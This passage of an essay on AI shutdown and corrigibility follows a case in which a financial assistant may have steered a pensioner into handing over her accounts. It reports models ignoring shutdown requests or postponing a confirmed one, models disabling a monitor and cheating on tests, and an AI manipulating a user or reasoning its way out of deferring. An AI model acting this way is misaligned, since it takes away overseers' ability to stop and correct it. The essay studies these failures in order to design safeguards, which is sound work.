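Without a signature check, models that resisted fake requests often ignored real ones too. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent when the researchers removed the check, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. The researchers also hid 32 fake stop requests in files that the models read as they worked. Qwen ignored all of them and Fable 5 obeyed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request, but it stopped for 26 of the fake ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both obeying real requests and ignoring fake ones.

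A signature would help Ruth's assistant tell her messages from Daniel's, at least while he doesn't have her password, but it can't show that she wrote freely. If the assistant is also allowed to ask whether she was free, it can give doubt about that as a reason to refuse any request, even a signed one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, warns against drawing large conclusions from shutdown tests. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown and went on solving maths problems. Nothing serious depended on the task, and another team removed the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. His caution is fair, and most of the rates in *ShutdownMod* are low. But the veto problem doesn't depend on models that resist by nature, because developers would create it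 themselves if they told an assistant to reject tainted requests.

Thorstad also defines the shutdown problem relative to circumstances, since the right response to a request may depend on the situation. That seems sensible for a car with a toddler inside, but an AI that judges its own circumstances can decide that they don't require it to stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. According to the paper, designing agents that defer only to legitimate authority while still refusing misuse is an unsolved problem.

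### What an AI gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple mathematical model of when an AI does better by letting a person overrule it. In the model, a robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

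Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting unasked is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot defers to a perfect judge, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth

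0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

This is better than doing nothing as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so even a rather poor judge is worth asking.

| What the robot does | Value to the person |
|---|---|
| Acts unasked | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 6 |
| Defers to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 |
| Defers to a judge it has steered into always approving | −2 |

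Deferring to a steered judge is worth no more than acting without asking. She is still right 60 percent of the time, and deferring to an equally accurate judge who erred as often on good actions as on harmful ones would be slightly worthwhile, at 0.4. The steered judge does worse because all her mistakes fall on harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person's decision doesn't depend on how good the action is, deferring never beats the better of acting and switching off. Ruth's approval is therefore valuable only if she would have rejected a bad proposal.

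The game also shows how an AI could reason its way to not deferring. Suppose the robot believes that the action is good with probability 0.9. It now expects 7 from acting unasked and 9 − 11*e* from deferring, so it defers only to a judge who errs less than about 18 percent of the time. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only to somebody perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Ruth's assistant could likewise come to see her as someone it shouldn't defer to, because she often tells it that she can't manage. But its own sympathy helped lead her to say that.

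The model covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many decisions and has the person also choose whether to oversee the robot, which is the choice Ruth is asking to make permanently.

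### When obedience is the safer mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts with an argument for sometimes overruling people. A robot receives orders from a person who makes mistakes. It can follow each order, or use her orders to estimate what she wants and act on that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and in the long run its advantage is larger when her orders are worse.

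The result changes if the robot's model of the person is wrong. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, which was much less harmful. Suppose Ruth's assistant keeps track of late fees, overdrafts and interest, but its model leaves out her wish to run her own affairs. It will treat "I want to approve them again" as a mistake.

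Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders no matter what and checks whether the model can explain each one on its own. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

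That advice works well for "stop", but not for "take over the accounts and stop asking me". An obedient assistant would carry out a request it had steered Ruth into making.

### A different rule for stopping and for handing over

A better rule depends on what a request does to the AI's power:

- If the request limits or stops the AI, the AI obeys at once, whatever it suspects.
- If the request extends the AI's authority, or has effects that nobody can undo, the AI waits for an independent check.

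The AI carries out other requests in the ordinary way. The reason for the difference lies in the cost of each mistake. Write *t* for the chance that a request is tainted, *L* for the harm of acting on a tainted request and *D* for the harm of holding up a free one. Acting at once costs less on average than waiting if *tL* is smaller than (1 − *t*)*D*, which means that

*t* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose that obeying a forced order to stop would leave Ruth with a few late bills, a harm of 1, while ignoring a freely given one would take away her control of her money, a harm of 50. The assistant should then stop unless the chance of taint is above 98 percent. For a handover, acting on a tainted request would do her a harm of 50 and a two-week delay would do a harm of 1, so the assistant should wait if the chance of taint is above 2 percent.

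The formula would still let an assistant ignore an order to stop if it was 99 percent sure of coercion, and a deceptive assistant could always report 99 percent. The rule therefore doesn't let the AI judge whether an order to stop was given freely. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) supports this by describing a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never allowed. Designers therefore have to rank the command above every other objective.

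The rule also reduces what the assistant can gain by influencing Ruth. If it talks her into handing over the accounts, somebody else reviews the request and the assistant doesn't simply get them. The assistant could still try to influence the reviewer, so how well the rule works depends on how good the review is.

Perez offers some evidence about which mistake is more common. Two language models coded incidents from a public database of harm caused by AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system, which is a reason to make stopping easy. But a database of harmful AI incidents would mostly miss cases in which someone wrongly stopped a useful system, so it can't show how often that happens.

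Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an assistant whose developers label each type of action by whether it needs the user's approval. Uploading a file always does, and scrolling never does. For doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. If that model also ran the assistant, it would again be judging its own proposals.

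In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort software actions into five levels of reversibility. On recorded runs, their system required approval for the relevant action in all 29 attacks they could attribute. A simpler rule, based on whether an action only reads data or also changes it, did so in 18. Their system added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But for about a quarter of the tools they could compare, the tool's own labels differed from their draft ratings. They also found that whether someone can undo an action depends on what the system saved beforehand and what happened afterwards. For example, a bank can cancel a standing order that Ruth regrets, but it may not be able to recover money already sent to a fraudster.

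### What formal definitions of control leave open

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define control over a system's shutdown by three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the person asks it to, and so does any other system it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse for her than stopping it, judged on the information she has.
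- **Caution:** on average, shutting the system down doesn't leave her worse off than a chosen neutral level.

A system that is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant can't harm her on average. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If Ruth forgets how to pay her bills, for example, she may never dare to stop the assistant, however obedient it is.

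Carey and Everitt compare this with a system that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what he really wants and then does the opposite of what he says. It shuts down in all the right cases, but it gets in his way if he changes his mind and just wants it to obey him. Similarly, an assistant might ignore Ruth's order to stop because it has correctly guessed her deeper wishes. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a system won't obstruct a person who changes her mind, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

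The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. The person is better off on the whole, so even a vigilant person has no reason to shut the AI down. Ruth's assistant could likewise save her money, stop whenever she asked and still talk her into a handover. The conditions are also hard to test, because two of them refer to the person's true values, and the person must stay vigilant at all times.

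*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to build the willingness to stop into almost any goal. The method first lets the agent refuse shutdowns and other updates without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent them. If it accepts one, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus.

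In Hudson's example, a robot on a grid has a target to reach, but it has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. The table uses invented rewards and a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target, refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight to the target, accepts shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
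| Disables the requests first, refuses shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disables the requests first, accepts shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing to shut down. Under the transformed goal, it does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent with the transformed goal. The change made them easier to stop, but they still cheated in about 92 percent of attempts.

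The transformation covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. If the app on Ruth's phone is such a channel, a message she types under Daniel's threat counts as a proper update. Hudson warns designers to choose carefully which channels to designate, who may use them and for which changes. Ruth's message alone could be enough to stop her assistant, but extending its authority could also require confirmation from an independent expert.

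The method does little about how the assistant might obtain the handover request. Hudson notes that it gives the assistant no strict reason to avoid actions that prevent updates without sacrificing anything, and the assistant gives up nothing by making a kind remark. Apart from resisting updates, the transformed goal also favours the same actions as the original. If the original goal rewarded the assistant for controlling the accounts, the new one would still reward it for reminding Ruth of the gas bill.

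### Hard cases

Suppose an AI adjusts the ventilators on a hospital ward, and a man with a gun forces the doctor in charge to order the AI to shut down. The order is plainly coerced, but the rule requires the AI to obey at once. If the ventilators stop when the AI does, the patients will die.

Perez compares cases like this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can release the substance that operators are trying to contain, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act rarely helps decide what that state is. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt make a similar point about an AI running an electricity network. They think shutdown should ideally end the system's influence on the world and return control to people responsibly.

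Suppose a gunman forces the shutdown of an AI that controls hospital ventilators. Engineers can design the ventilators to work without the AI, so that when it stops making decisions, they keep their last safe settings and an alarm calls the nurses. The shutdown then doesn't harm the patients. Turning off the ventilators too would be irreversible, so someone the gunman isn't threatening needs to check that request.

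An orderly handover can become another way for an AI to refuse a request. In *ShutdownMod*, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted some finished work. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* describes a more cooperative, hypothetical agent that is painting a car when its principal tells it to shut down. The agent starts to put away the brushes and asks whether to stop immediately or tidy the paint first. Asking is reasonable as long as the agent stops immediately if told to. On the ward, the engineers should set the handover steps and a time limit in advance, so that the AI can't extend them.

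Sometimes no safe fallback exists, because the AI controls a treatment that no nurse can take over. Obeying an order to stop would then kill the patient, while refusing would give the AI a veto over being stopped. No rule for handling requests can solve this problem once the order is given. The hospital made its mistake earlier, when it put a system it couldn't safely stop in charge of the treatment.

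Even a request to stop something can be harmful. Suppose Daniel forces Ruth to write, "Stop warning the bank about unusual payments." The request limits what the assistant does, but it also removes a protection against Daniel. A safer design leaves those warnings to the bank, so that they continue when the assistant is switched off. Similarly, someone might force an engineer to shut an AI down so that it can be restarted with new instructions. The AI should stop at once, but restarting it with those instructions should require a check. Perez surveyed forty sets of rules and guidelines on AI and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

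Some requests to give an assistant more authority are urgent. If Ruth breaks her hip and asks the assistant from the ambulance to pay everything, a two-week delay could seriously harm her. The assistant could pay her existing bills at their usual amounts for a month, and then the permission would expire. This covers the emergency without accepting her request that the assistant permanently stop asking her.

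### What checking costs

Tainted requests are probably rare, so most of the people a check delays will have decided freely. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are tainted, and a check catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 80 tainted requests and 990 free ones, so only about 7.5 percent of its flags would be right. It would also miss 20 tainted requests.

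At £200 for an hour with a solicitor, reviewing the flagged requests costs £214,000, or £2,675 for each tainted request found.

The rule flags fewer free requests by mistake because it checks fewer requests. Suppose that only 500 of the 10,000 requests extend the AI's authority or have irreversible effects, and that these include half of the tainted ones. The same check flags 40 tainted requests and 45 free ones, so 47 percent of the flags are correct. The other 50 tainted requests go unchecked, but people can undo those if they discover the problem.

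People also pay less attention to checks they see all the time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex because a system asks too often. Ruth was tired of approving things when she made her request, and frequent warnings about her freedom would add to that fatigue.

A check that compares a request with earlier wishes will tend to flag people who have changed their minds, including those with good reasons, so they will be delayed more often than others. Suppose that 300 of the 9,900 people making free requests have changed their minds for good reasons, and that the check flags 240 of them. The other 750 wrong flags are spread over the remaining 9,600 people. The 300 then face an 80 percent chance of delay, against about 8 percent for everyone else. If Ruth had changed her mind because her eyesight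 had failed, she would probably have to explain herself to a stranger.

Paternalism is also a danger. A solicitor who thinks the handover unwise may be tempted to call it tainted, and people may suspect a pensioner's request more readily than a younger person's identical one. The expert should report any evidence of influence, not whether he would make the same choice. The person should be able to see the expert's reasons and ask someone else to review them, provided the new reviewer knows about the first decision.

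Privacy is harder to protect. Eight months of conversation include details of Ruth's health, her worries about Daniel and things her neighbour told her in confidence. She may reasonably refuse to let a solicitor read them. Her refusal would leave him with less evidence, so the assistant should get less authority than it otherwise might, even though refusing isn't evidence of manipulation.

### Ruth's request, step by step

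Before Ruth starts using the assistant, her bank could ask how she would like to handle her payments in a year's time and what might change her mind. Suppose she writes that she wants to keep approving them herself for as long as she can read the screen, and the bank stores her answer where the assistant can't edit it. Nine months later, her request contradicts that answer, although she can still read the screen. The bank asks her what changed, but doesn't hold her to her old wish.

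The bank then chooses an expert from a rota, without the assistant's involvement, and pays the expert a flat fee whatever the result. The expert interviews Ruth alone. Solicitors and organ-donation assessors already interview people this way, though nobody designed those interviews to detect an AI's influence.

With Ruth's permission, the expert also gets the full log instead of a summary. Two hundred evenings are too many for him to read, but he can read fifteen that the bank's computer picks at random. If the assistant encouraged Ruth's doubts on forty of the evenings, the sample will include three of those on average, and there is only about a 3 percent chance that it will include none. He can also search the log for every mention of the gas bill. Random sampling stops the assistant from choosing what he sees, but he may still not recognise sympathy as a problem when he reads it.

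The next step is a two-week wait, during which the assistant prepares payments as before and doesn't bring up a handover. Time alone probably won't undo much of the assistant's influence. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of a single AI conversation took months to fade. At a constant rate, only about a tenth of it would have faded after two weeks, though people may forget faster at first. The wait is more useful if Ruth pays a few bills without the assistant's help. She believes she can't manage, and paying them herself would give her some evidence about whether that's true that didn't come from the assistant.

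If Ruth still wants the handover, it starts with a step she can reverse. For three months, the assistant pays the regular bills under £200 and Ruth approves everything else. The bank sends her a paper list of the payments and keeps a copy of the old settings, which she can restore at once with a single message. The assistant's permission expires unless she renews it.

The earlier formula shows why a small first step helps. Suppose the chance that Ruth's request is tainted starts at 30 percent, and the expert misses 20 percent of tainted requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of free ones. If he approves, the chance falls to about 8 percent, still well above the 2 percent limit for a full handover. But if the harm to Ruth from a tainted trial would be only 4 instead of 50, the limit for the trial is 20 percent, so it can go ahead. If all the doubt concerns slow influence, which the expert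 misses 80 percent of the time, his approval lowers the chance only to about 27 percent. That is above the trial's limit, so the trial should be smaller, perhaps covering only the electricity and water bills.

The evidence for the parts of this arrangement is uneven. The value of deferring to a fallible judge is a mathematical result about a simple model. Researchers, including Waghmare and Sufi, have tested gates on irreversible actions, but with software agents. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that damaged correct work after someone falsely accused them of a mistake. A gate that withheld destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence that others could check, or the user confirmed a second time, reduced unnecessary corrections by about 72 percent. A second confirmation from Ruth would add little. In her case, the recorded wishes, the sampled log, the fortnight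 and the three-month trial are proposals, as is their combination.

When the three months end, Ruth should handle all her payments herself for a month before she decides whether to extend the trial. Otherwise she could lose the habit and, in practice, be unable to take back control. If the expert is still unsure after that, the bank can renew the same limited permission, so that Ruth can have her regular bills paid without first proving that her wish was free.
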